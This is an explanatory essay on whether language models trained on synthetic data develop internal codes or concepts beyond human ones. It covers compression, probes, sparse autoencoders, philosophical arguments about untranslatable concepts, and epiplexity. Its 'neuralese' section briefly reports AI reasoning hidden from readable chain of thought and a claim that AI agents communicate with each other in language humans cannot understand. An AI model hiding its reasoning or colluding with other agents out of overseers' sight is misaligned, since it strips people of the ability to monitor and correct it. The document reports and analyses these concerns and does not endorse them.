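# Can language models trained on synthetic data form internal codes that go beyond human concepts?

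## The claim, and how models represent things

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of units, such as pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers train it on enormous collections of text, adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. For most of the technology's history, people wrote nearly all of that text. Developers now add growing amounts of synthetic data, which models, programs or simulators produce. They also apply the same method to sequences that represent patches of an image, frames of video or the letters of a DNA molecule.

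These two trends have led some people to expect that a model trained mainly on machine-made pictures, films or genomes, with only a small share of human descriptions, will develop its own compact set of tokens. The model would have to learn the regularities in the data to predict it well, and would eventually pack a whole skill, such as painting, filmmaking or genome editing, into those tokens. One token might stand for a combination of lighting and pacing that no director has singled out, or for a pattern of DNA changes that has no name in biology. People could look at the results and still be unable to say what the tokens meant.

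The scenario bundles four separate claims:

1. Synthetic data can hold structure that people did not put there.
2. Models form codes of their own, a code being any system of internal or output units that a model uses to carry information.
3. Those codes work as languages.
4. The units of those codes are concepts that people lack.

Each claim can be true even if the next one is false. A program that plays chess against itself may generate games full of patterns that nobody planned, but a model trained on those games may still learn only shallow habits, with no internal unit for any of the patterns. Product barcodes are a reliable code with millions of entries, but they do not combine into sentences. Morse code can express a full language and most people cannot read it, but every unit in it stands for a familiar letter or numeral. Evidence that a model has a private code therefore does not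 establish that the code is a language, and a short description may still capture what an unfamiliar unit represents.

Some researchers expect the claim about new concepts to come true. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post on work with Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim, refers to "alien concepts" that models derive from data. It bases this on the complexity of what goes into a model: trillions of tokens of text, varied training signals and quirks of design. This argument is weaker evidence than an example of such a concept would be.

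### Tokens, embeddings and activations

A token is a unit that a model reads or writes, drawn from a fixed list. A model might read the word "repainted" as three tokens, "re", "paint" and "ed", each with its own number in the list. In a model of DNA, a token can be a single letter: A, C, G or T.

A token's number is arbitrary, so the network first replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers learned for that token. Embeddings in large models contain thousands of numbers, but with only two, "blue" might have the embedding (0.9, 0.2), "green" (0.8, 0.3) and "Tuesday" (−0.5, 0.7). "Blue" and "green" end up close together because they occur in similar contexts, without anyone labelling them as colours.

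Activations are the numbers a network computes at its inner layers while processing an input. The token "bank" starts with the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank". Later layers mix in information from the preceding word, so the activations for "bank" then differ between the two phrases. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, in this case which kind of bank the text is about.

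The network's last layer turns activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The painter mixed blue and yellow to get", a good model puts most of the probability on "green". Training by next-token prediction compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's parameters to make that token slightly more probable after the same text.

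### Prediction as compression

Anyone who can predict a sequence can also store it in less space. If a model gave probability p to the token that came next, an ideal encoding spends log₂(1/p) bits on that token. "Green" costs one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and four bits if the model gave it 1/16. The costs add up over a sequence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a study of text compression with language models, gives the approximate total as

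$$\log_2\frac{1}{p_1} + \log_2\frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \log_2\frac{1}{p_n},$$

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability that it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on up to the last of the n tokens.

A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to this total. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the first letter, A, a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps only the part from 0 to 0.45. The model then gives I a probability of 0.6, and the interval shrinks to 0.09 to 0.36, a width of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. After the last letter, the encoder outputs a binary number that identifies the final interval. Probable letters shrink the interval less, and a wider interval needs fewer digits. A decoder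 with the same model can retrace the steps to recover the string exactly. Standard training also minimises the sum above, so training a language model amounts to training a compressor.

Language models can also compress data unlike most of what they were trained on. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained primarily on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reached 30.3%. Chinchilla's figures exclude the size of the model itself. The smaller Llama 2 compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but when Delétang and colleagues counted the model's parameters, the total was about fourteen times the original. Breadth of training also mattered, since a small network trained only on Wikipedia compressed text well but made images more than twice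 as large.

Compression is the best theoretical reason to expect codes that go beyond human concepts. A model saves bits whenever it represents a regularity in its data, and the training objective favours neither regularities that people have words for nor strange ones. Where a human concept already summarises the data compactly, as "green" probably does for paint, compression pushes the model towards that concept.

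### Synthetic data and the places a code can live

Much synthetic data is rewritten human text. A model turns an encyclopaedia article into questions and answers, or uses a research paper to write a related document, such as a program that implements the paper's method. The content comes from the human source and from what the rewriting model learned from other human text.

Developers can also let a model attempt a task many times and keep only the good attempts. The attempts are sorted by a verifier, which can be a rule, a proof checker, an experiment, a person or another model. If a proof checker passes three attempts out of a thousand, the selection adds the knowledge of which three are correct, which the model's guesses lacked.

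Programs and self-play can supply data without any human examples. For example, a simulator can calculate the paths of colliding billiard balls, and a chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from the results. People wrote the rules of chess but foresaw few of their consequences. The idea that synthetic data can contain structure nobody put there is most plausible for such data and least plausible for rewritten text.

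After training, a model's code can exist in its activations, in a codebook or in written text. Activations stay inside the network, and people need special tools to interpret them. A codebook is a numbered list of learned vectors. The model uses it to replace raw data with discrete tokens, so that a picture becomes a sequence such as 512, 87, 3040. In written text the words look ordinary, but models may have given them meanings of their own. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a simulated town where AI agents used "clean null" for a claim that someone had properly tested without finding an effect, a definition few people would guess from the words.

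### Looking inside with probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen fact from a model's activations. To check whether a model represents the colour of an object, they collect activations from many inputs, label each with the object's colour, and train the probe on some of them. If the probe correctly predicts the colour for the rest, the activations carry that information.

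Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, applied this method to a model trained entirely on synthetic data. The model is tiny by current standards, but the experiment shows clearly what a probe can establish. They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. Their version had an eight-by-eight grid and five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each one on five random grids. Each training example contained the five starting grids, the five final grids and then the program, but not the robot's positions in between.

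By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new problems. Jin and Rinard recorded its activations as it wrote, then trained probes to predict from them the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Their strongest probe scored 82.3% on a combined measure of the three. In the second half of training, probe scores and the share of correct programs rose together.

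An obvious objection was that the activations might hold only a list of the instructions so far, and that the probe, which had trained on the right answers, might have learned to work out the robot's path from that list. To test this, the researchers changed what the instructions meant. In one version they swapped the meanings of left and right turns, and in another they gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right", for instance, moved the robot forward. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to find the resulting robot states in the old activations. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should have done as well as the original one.

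| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the new probes did worse, and Jin and Rinard concluded that the model itself represented the real meanings. But the drops were modest. The strongest probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped, so a capable probe can evidently work out much of the meaning itself. It also remains unclear whether the model used its representation of the robot to choose instructions. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard called this an open question that the experiments were not designed to answer.

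The study is good evidence that a model can form its own internal code from synthetic data, since the training data didn't state the robot's intermediate positions. It doesn't show that models form concepts people lack. Position, direction and obstacle are everyday concepts, and the researchers chose them before looking for them in the model. Every probe has this limit, because someone must supply the labels.

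A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes a list of activations, x, and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m.$$

Each d is a fixed direction in activation space, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. A layer might have a thousand activations and the dictionary sixteen thousand features. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and large or numerous nonzero values of f, so nearly all the values are zero for any one input. Researchers then collect the inputs on which a feature is strong and look for what those inputs share. If all of them mention sunsets, researchers label the feature "sunset".

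Human concepts thus enter only at the end, so the method is better suited to searching for unfamiliar ones. When the inputs for a feature share nothing a reader can name, the feature may represent a concept that has no word, or it may be an artifact of the tool. Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) dates the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024 and lists several known faults. Some features never become active, some duplicate others, some split or absorb one another, and retraining from a different random start can produce a different set. An unnameable feature that disappears after retraining is weak evidence of a new concept. A newer tool, Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, turns activations into a written explanation and then tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone.

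### The word "neuralese"

Public discussion of machine codes often uses the word "neuralese", whose meaning has changed several times. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed it for the messages that neural networks learn to send one another in cooperative games. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other must cross an intersection without colliding. The networks driving them exchange lists of numbers, and training shapes those messages only through success or failure in the game.

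The three Berkeley researchers wanted to translate such messages without any bilingual texts. They counted a message and an English phrase as equivalent if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Their procedure measures how much the two sets of beliefs differ and picks the phrase with the smallest difference, even when no phrase fits well. They imagined one language with a name for every shape and another that distinguishes only shapes with few sides from shapes with many. Translating "hexagon" into the second language gives "many", which is the nearest match but loses information.

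Later writers used the word "neuralese" for reasoning rather than messages. Current models work through hard problems by writing intermediate text, called the chain of thought, which people can read. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes "neuralese recurrence and memory", which would let a model reason at length without writing its thoughts down. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, uses the word in this narrow sense, to mean a stream of numbers that replaces the written chain of thought.

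People began to dispute the definition in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's Astra model passes data through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026) notes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that researchers sometimes call the output of such a block neuralese. Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI rejected the label for Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the model's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

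In December 2026, Microsoft used "neuralese" more broadly, for any AI reasoning or communication that people cannot see or understand. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that agents were beginning to communicate "in language that humans don't understand, called neuralese" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *President of Microsoft Warns That AI Agents Are Colluding With Each Other*). Scribner (2026) notes in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* that Smith did not specify which agents he meant or how widespread the practice was, and that researchers had seen neuralese only in controlled experiments.

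## What would make a code a language and its units new concepts

A code is a language only if its units behave in certain ways, and researchers can check much of that behaviour before they know what any unit means. Smith's phrase implies that an exchange is a language if people cannot read it, but people cannot read an encrypted bank transfer either.

### Three tests for a language

Suppose two programs exchange strings of invented syllables while they move crates around a warehouse, and the syllable "ka" occurs in hundreds of their messages. If "ka" always goes with heavy crates, whether the message is about lifting, stacking or searching, it makes the same contribution in different contexts, as a word does. The messages are closer to barcodes if "ka" isn't consistently connected with anything and each message works only as a whole.

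A second test is whether meaning depends on order. "The crate is on the pallet" and "the pallet is on the crate" contain the same words but describe different stacks. If the programs' code has this property, swapping the syllables that mean crate and pallet should make the receiving program swap their places in the stack. A code doesn't pass just because shuffling ruins its messages, since shuffling also ruins a telephone number. A code that fails could still have a grammar that relies little on order, as Latin does by showing who did what mainly through word endings.

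The most demanding test is whether parts combine into new messages. Ten objects and ten actions give a hundred possible instructions. A code needs a hundred entries if it stores each instruction separately, but only twenty if it combines an entry for the object with one for the action. To find out which kind of code the programs use, a researcher can leave ten instructions out of training and see whether the receiver carries them out correctly the first time.

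Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, examined reuse and order in language models that read English. They gave LLaMA3-70B definitions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the matching word. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, the model gave exactly the right word 89.45% of the time. The researchers also recorded its activations just before each answer and used them to measure how similar the concepts were to one another. The pattern of similarities with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the pattern from 120 examples, compared with 0.80 for a single example. Given enough examples, the relations among the concepts hardly depended on the context. The model's answers were also sensitive to scrambled word order, but that result concerns how it reads English and does not show that its internal code has a grammar.

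### What counts as a concept

Esperanto passes all three tests with words for familiar things, so the claim about new concepts needs its own standard.

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts. "A dog", "the colour red" and "words of praise" qualify, and so does a unit with no natural human description. They set stricter requirements for a feature, the structure in a model's activations that represents a concept. A feature must predict when the concept is present, and changing it must change the model's behaviour to match. They also warn that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect the choices of whoever wrote it, since several explanations can fit the same behaviour.

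Many philosophers are stricter about what counts as having a concept. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, under which someone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, a person who understands "the lake is deep" and "the well is dirty" can also understand "the lake is dirty" and "the well is deep". If a model's unit for candlelight responds to candlelit faces but never to candlelit tables or walls, then by Evans's standard the model lacks the concept of candlelight.

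Another tradition ties concepts to reasons. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot sorts objects reliably, but it does not know that a red thing is coloured or that it cannot also be green all over. On this view, having a concept means being able to correctly infer one judgement from another. To count as a concept, a unit in a model would have to affect the model's inferences, and other evidence would have to be able to overrule it.

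Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, treats a concept as one part of a description of everything an agent has experienced, divided so that any one part can be recovered from the others. For example, if the third of three binary digits is 1 when the other two differ and 0 when they match, any two digits determine the remaining one. Splitting experience into parts usually takes extra bits because the parts repeat some information, and Hu counts a split as natural when it adds few bits. Good concepts also take little information to communicate. To tell a friend that avocados are edible, a person needs to give only a few examples or typical features of avocados, rather than describe every avocado.

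The loose definition is the better starting point for machine codes, because a strict one could rule out new concepts before anyone has looked for them. Researchers can then check separately whether a unit combines freely with others and whether it is used in reasoning.

### Four grades of novelty

The mildest kind of new concept is an unnamed one, which has no single word for it but can be described in a short phrase. For example, a model trained on photographs might have a unit for the strip of light under a closed door.

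An undiscovered concept is one that no person has held before but that people can learn. For example, a film model might divide the distance viewers' eyes have to travel across the screen at each cut by the length of the previous shot, and high values of this ratio might predict where audiences lose track of the story. Even if no editor had ever thought about this ratio, any editor could use it after reading a paragraph about it.

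No description of workable length can adequately convey an untranslatable concept, though people might learn it from examples. A model trained on paintings could have a unit that recognises one forger's work from hundreds of slight tendencies in the brushwork, none of them decisive. A full description would fill volumes, but a curator might still learn to spot the forgeries by studying a thousand labelled pictures.

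An unlearnable concept is one that people could not learn in any way. For example, a genome model might respond to a property that depends on 40,000 DNA letters at once, with no simpler rule that determines it and no resemblance between cases that a person could learn to notice. Scientists could still use the model to identify genomes with the property and act on the results without learning the concept themselves.

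Hu's framework helps make "workable length" more exact. Let K(c | s) be the length of the shortest program that produces the concept c given s, the experience that speaker and listener share. Because K depends on s, whether a concept is translatable depends on the audience. For "horse", K is small when an English speaker talks to a Chinese speaker, since both know horses and only need to match two words. It is much larger for a listener from a place without horses, who needs an account of the animal's anatomy and behaviour.

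No procedure can calculate K in general, although every description that works sets an upper limit on it. One good description therefore shows that a concept is translatable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't.

People can also learn expressions they cannot translate. Sankey (1990) points out in *In defence of untranslatability* that bilingual people do not translate in their heads while they talk, and that children learn a first language without another to translate it into. An adult may likewise come to understand a foreign expression that has no equivalent in their own language. That language can then borrow the word, and some researchers similarly propose coining new words for machine concepts.

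### Odd categories are cheap

Categories that match no human word are easy to produce. A set of twenty pictures has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets, and people have names for almost none of them.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that even a perfect fit with past data does not make a category a good one. He invented the word "grue", which describes an object that is green and examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald dug up in 2031.

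Grue looks contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman responded by defining "bleen" as blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with grue and bleen, "green" looks contrived, because it means grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. A concept's apparent simplicity therefore depends on the vocabulary one starts with, and a neural network does not start with a human vocabulary.

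Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a record of use in successful predictions. This favours old concepts over new ones, so it would be an unfair standard for machine codes. A fairer standard is whether a unit helps a model predict games or genomes it has not seen before, a test that grue will fail in 2031.

### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable language?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes no sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

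1. Having a set of concepts goes with having a language, so two groups have different sets only if their languages resist translation.
2. A wholly alien set would belong to a language that was "largely true but not translatable".
3. People understand truth in another language only through translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth to pair each foreign sentence with a translation: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.
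4. Nobody can therefore make sense of a language that is largely true but wholly untranslatable.

Davidson then turned to partial differences. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, the friend probably uses the word "yawl" in an unusual way. An interpreter reaches that conclusion by assuming that speakers are right about most things, which is called the principle of charity. Davidson argued that interpretation could not begin without this assumption. When differences remain, no evidence can force an interpreter to attribute them to the speaker's concepts instead of the speaker's beliefs.

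He did accept that one language may have terms with no match in another, as long as enough of the rest can be translated. His argument therefore counts against a wholly untranslatable language but not against individual untranslatable units.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that reality may contain things people could never conceive. As Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel considers people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They can never grasp some truths that other adults understand. There might also be beings whose minds exceed those of ordinary adults by as much, and these beings might understand truths that no human could.

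Edward objects that Nagel never addresses Davidson's reason for tying truth to translation, and offers a better example. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign because the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. The players explain why and demonstrate on the board, but the child cannot follow, despite already having every concept in the explanation. So a translation into familiar words can exist and still be beyond its audience, which Davidson's argument allows. A million-page description of a unit in a genome model might be accurate and leave every reader as puzzled as before.

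The philosopher Timothy Williamson imagined superintelligent Martians whose language is mostly closed to humans. *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) replies on Davidson's behalf that if the Martians do speak a language, they could add their terms to English, which already contains expressions such as "Hausdorff space" that many speakers will never understand. The paper adds that a system beyond human grasp even in principle has nothing to do with truth and is not a language. But refusing to call such a system a language does not show that it is impossible. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, also objects to the principle that all languages are mutually translatable, arguing that it conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve.

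Success in action is evidence that a distinction is real, even when we cannot translate it. Mantykoski describes a community of colour-blind speakers who have one word, "gred", for both red and green things. They cannot see the difference, but people who can are very good at finding strawberries in a field, which gives the colour-blind speakers good reason to believe the difference is real. Similarly, if a model keeps succeeding by using a unit nobody can describe, its success suggests that the unit tracks a real distinction, but does not establish that the unit belongs to a language.

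### A separate world inside the model?

In *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024), the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi gives the idea of alien concepts a different basis: Immanuel Kant's notion of synthesis, in which the mind combines many separate items into an ordered whole. She argues that language models do something similar with their learned vectors. They have no senses, and in her view their words do not refer to anything in the outside world, so the result is "not the world as such but a world". A model can link the English word "sea" to the Italian "mare", but not to memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

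Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees that language models produce real language through synthesis, but uses Davidson to reject the idea of a separate world. People can spot a model's mistakes only because they assume most of its output is about the same things they talk about. The output's connection to those things is indirect, through the people who wrote the training text. Denson adds that nobody can translate between a model's vectors and human sentences, any more than between brain activity and sentences. He concludes that no translation has failed here, so there is no sign of an alien set of concepts.

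Denson's case is convincing for the English that chatbots write. It is weaker for models trained on simulated games or DNA, because no human writers connect the data to the world, although people can still examine the same games and molecules. A lack of human senses need not prevent shared understanding. Nagel suggested in his Tanner Lectures that people might share an understanding of physics with creatures to whom things looked quite different, because physics relies on mathematical structure.

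The point about vectors is also not conclusive. Andreas, Dragan and Klein's method, which matches messages to phrases by the beliefs they give a listener, works even when the message is not a sentence. Researchers can likewise ask how much of the information in an activation a description captures.

### Can anything learn a basic concept?

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that some concepts cannot be learned at all:

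1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing the hypothesis on examples.
2. Nobody can form a hypothesis without already having the concepts in it.
3. A primitive concept is not built from other concepts, so the only correct hypothesis about it contains that same concept.
4. A learner must therefore already have every primitive concept, and cannot acquire one by learning.

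Someone can learn "bachelor" by guessing that it means "unmarried man". But if "red" is primitive, the right guess is "things that are red", and only someone who already has the concept can make that guess. On Fodor's view, then, training could give a model only new combinations of the concepts it began with, and people could not learn a primitive concept from a model either.

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey answered with a process she calls bootstrapping in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Toddlers first recite "one, two, three, four" like a rhyme, without knowing how many things each word stands for. They slowly learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before it, and they can then work out what "seven" means. The number words start as placeholders and acquire meaning later.

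Fodor objected that a child who makes this leap must already be able to think of "one more". He may be right, but the child can then think about exact numbers that it couldn't think about before.

Another reply is that not all learning involves testing hypotheses. Training a neural network consists of many small numerical adjustments, none of which involves stating a candidate definition. The model in Jin and Rinard's robot experiment came to represent positions that its training data never gave, without anything resembling the hypothesis "this is what position means". A defender of Fodor can say that the network's design already allowed for such a representation, but this shows only that the network could acquire the representation, not that it had it before training.

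This reply also applies to people, since they too learn from examples without definitions. Chess grandmasters, for instance, have learned concepts from a self-taught program by studying positions. Fodor's argument therefore does not rule out new concepts, but it is a reason to check whether a supposedly new unit is only a mixture of old ones.

### Units that reflect the network or the data format

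Neural networks can misclassify an image after changes too small for people to notice. Research on such images suggests that some networks rely on features that help them label ordinary pictures correctly but make no sense to people. The American philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) whether these features are discoveries or by-products of the network's processing. Applied to machine concepts in general, the objection is this:

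1. A unit helps a network predict data it has not seen before.
2. The pattern behind its success may come from the world, from the way people recorded the data, or from the network's own processing.
3. A test with the same network and more data from the same source leaves all of these possibilities open.
4. Success on such a test therefore does not show that the unit represents anything in the world.

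Suppose a laboratory reads DNA from sick patients on one machine and from healthy people on another. A model could predict illness from tiny differences between the machines, and its unit for "illness" would be useless to a doctor. JPEG, the common photo format, compresses pictures in square blocks, so a unit in an image model might respond to the edges of the blocks. Sparse autoencoders can also add artefacts, and Barez and colleagues warn that these can include features the original model lacks.

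Researchers can answer the objection case by case by testing a unit on data from another machine or format, retraining the network from a different random start, looking for the same unit with another tool, or experimenting on what the unit supposedly represents. Agreement between models is useful but limited evidence. Among the 67 models that Xu and colleagues tested, those that found the right word for over 70% of definitions organised concepts in similar ways. This similarity is unlikely to be a quirk of one network, but the models had all learned from human text and could share its quirks.

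An artefact can still be useful once people know what causes it. For example, a star's motion shifts the colour of its light, and astronomers use that shift to measure the star's speed.

### New mixtures and new spaces

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three forms of creativity, which Franceschelli and Musolesi apply to language models in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as in a western set on a submarine. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules, as in a painting that shows a scene from an unusual angle but still follows the laws of perspective. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as the Cubists did when they showed an object from several sides at once.

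The same distinction helps sort machine concepts. A new mixture combines parts that people already have, so a short description will often capture it. A new space adds a dimension that those parts do not cover. To tell them apart, researchers can try to predict a unit's activity from features that people have already named. If a few of those features are enough, the unit is a mixture. If much of its activity remains unexplained, and the unexplained part still helps with new cases, the unit may represent a new dimension.

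Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that AI agents can combine and explore but not yet transform. They note that GPT-5.2 derived a new theoretical physics formula by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, but class this as extending existing knowledge. Their main reason is that a language model stays within human limits because it picks likely continuations according to a model of human language.

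They make an exception for models whose later training has pushed them away from the human pattern. That exception is large, because training with a verifier can do this, and a system that learns through self-play may use no human text at all. Their conclusion therefore does not settle what such systems can do. They also consider transformational creativity very hard to test for, since designing a good test would itself require such creativity.

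### A checklist

These questions apply to any machine code, and a code may do well on some and badly on others:

1. **Reuse:** Does a unit make the same contribution in different contexts?
2. **Structure:** Does rearranging the units change the message in a systematic way?
3. **Combination:** Do familiar parts work in combinations that the system never practised?
4. **Prediction and use:** Does the unit help with new cases, and does changing it change what the model does?
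5. **Artefacts:** Does the unit survive retraining, a different tool and a different source of data?
6. **Description:** How long a description does a person need to sort new cases as the unit does?
7. **Learning:** Did anyone have the concept before, and can people acquire it from examples if descriptions fail?
8. **Mixture:** Can a few familiar concepts account for the unit?

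## Whether synthetic data can teach more than people put into it

A basic theorem of information theory seems to rule this out. Let W be something in the world, such as last night's weather in Oslo, and let X be a set of thermometer readings. Someone then turns X into Y, perhaps by averaging the readings, drawing a map or asking a language model for a thousand news reports about them. The data processing inequality states that

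$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W),$$

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about the weather but cannot add any. If the thermometers missed a frost in one suburb, the thousand reports can get it right only by luck.

Running data through a fixed program cannot increase its entropy, the average number of bits needed to record it. The randomness in a language model's output usually comes from a formula that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking digits. In this sense, a billion synthetic documents hold no more information than the model, prompts and seed that produced them, combined.

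Some systems learn a great deal from data they generate themselves. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, and it ended up with megabytes of knowledge about a game whose rules fit on a page.

### Information for a learner with limited computing

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the theorem but point out that it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A computer can multiply two prime numbers of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but no ordinary computer can recover the primes from the product. The product completely determines the primes, so an unlimited observer who has the product learns nothing from being told the primes. An observer with limited computing power does learn something, because they could not have worked out the primes themselves.

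Running a program can help a learner in the same way. The program determines its output, but a learner that cannot run it for long enough does not have that output. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies this idea to particle physics, where a simulation turns structure implicit in the equations into data that a limited learner can use.

The inequality still applies when W is a fact about the world, because computation can only supply the consequences of what the generator already had. For example, a model can't find the height of a mountain that nobody has measured by rewriting an encyclopaedia, however many times it does so.

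### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues separate what a limited learner can learn from what will always look random to it. They start from a two-part description of the data. One part is a program that gives a probability to every possible dataset, and the other is the remaining surprise, the log₂(1/p) bits that it takes to specify the actual data with the program's help. The best program within a time limit T is

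$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, 𝔼 is an average over the datasets that the source might produce, and 𝒫_T is the set of programs that finish within the time limit. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, and time-bounded entropy is the surprise that remains:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

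Suppose, for example, that a million bits of data allow three programs:

| Program | Length | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses the common patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Also lists many rare patterns | 400,000 | 650,000 | 1,050,000 |

The middle program has the smallest total, so the data has an epiplexity of 50,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 700,000 bits. Real coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than a very short one. The string 010101… has little of either.

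Computation does not always produce structure. A secure pseudorandom generator, the kind used in encryption, can stretch a short seed into a very long output. This output looks like pure noise to any observer with realistic computing limits, so its time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum and its epiplexity is close to zero.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. They record the loss, which is the model's surprise at each new piece of data before it trains on that piece, and add up how far the loss lies above its final level:

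$$S \approx \sum_i \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)} \right).$$

Z_i is the i-th piece of training data and P_i is the model just before it trains on Z_i. On a graph, the sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss fell in a straight line from five bits per token to three over a million tokens, the area would be a million bits. The area is small for noise, because the loss stays flat, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss drops at once. The estimate is rough. A more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller and takes two to ten times as long, but the two mostly agree on which datasets have more structure.

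Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Language models received a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned to do this almost immediately for rule 15 and made no progress for rule 30. For rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly, a sign of high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, so the length of a generator's program is a poor guide to how much models can learn from its output.

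Among natural data, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games, and small colour pictures had the least. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. In a separate estimate for much larger datasets, video had even less epiplexity than images of the same resolution, while replacing pixels with tokens from a codebook considerably raised the epiplexity of images. This counts against the idea that models will get a rich private code from pictures and film just because both are plentiful. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, and a lot of the structure a model learns may be useless for the task at hand.

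### Gliders in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how data can contain objects that do not appear in the rules used to generate it. The game takes place on a grid of fixed cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are.

Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life can be predicted without simulating every step. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted by one cell diagonally. A step-by-step simulation has to update the grid 4,000 times to find where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps, but someone who knows about gliders can divide 4,000 by four and place it 1,000 cells further along the diagonal. Other patterns stay still, blink or emit a stream of gliders, and many collisions between patterns have predictable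 results.

A learner without enough computing power to run the full simulation therefore does best by representing the kinds of object, their speeds and their collisions. Its program is longer than the rules of the game because it needs a catalogue of objects, but it runs much faster than the full simulation. A learner with unlimited computing power would not need the catalogue, because it could just apply the rules.

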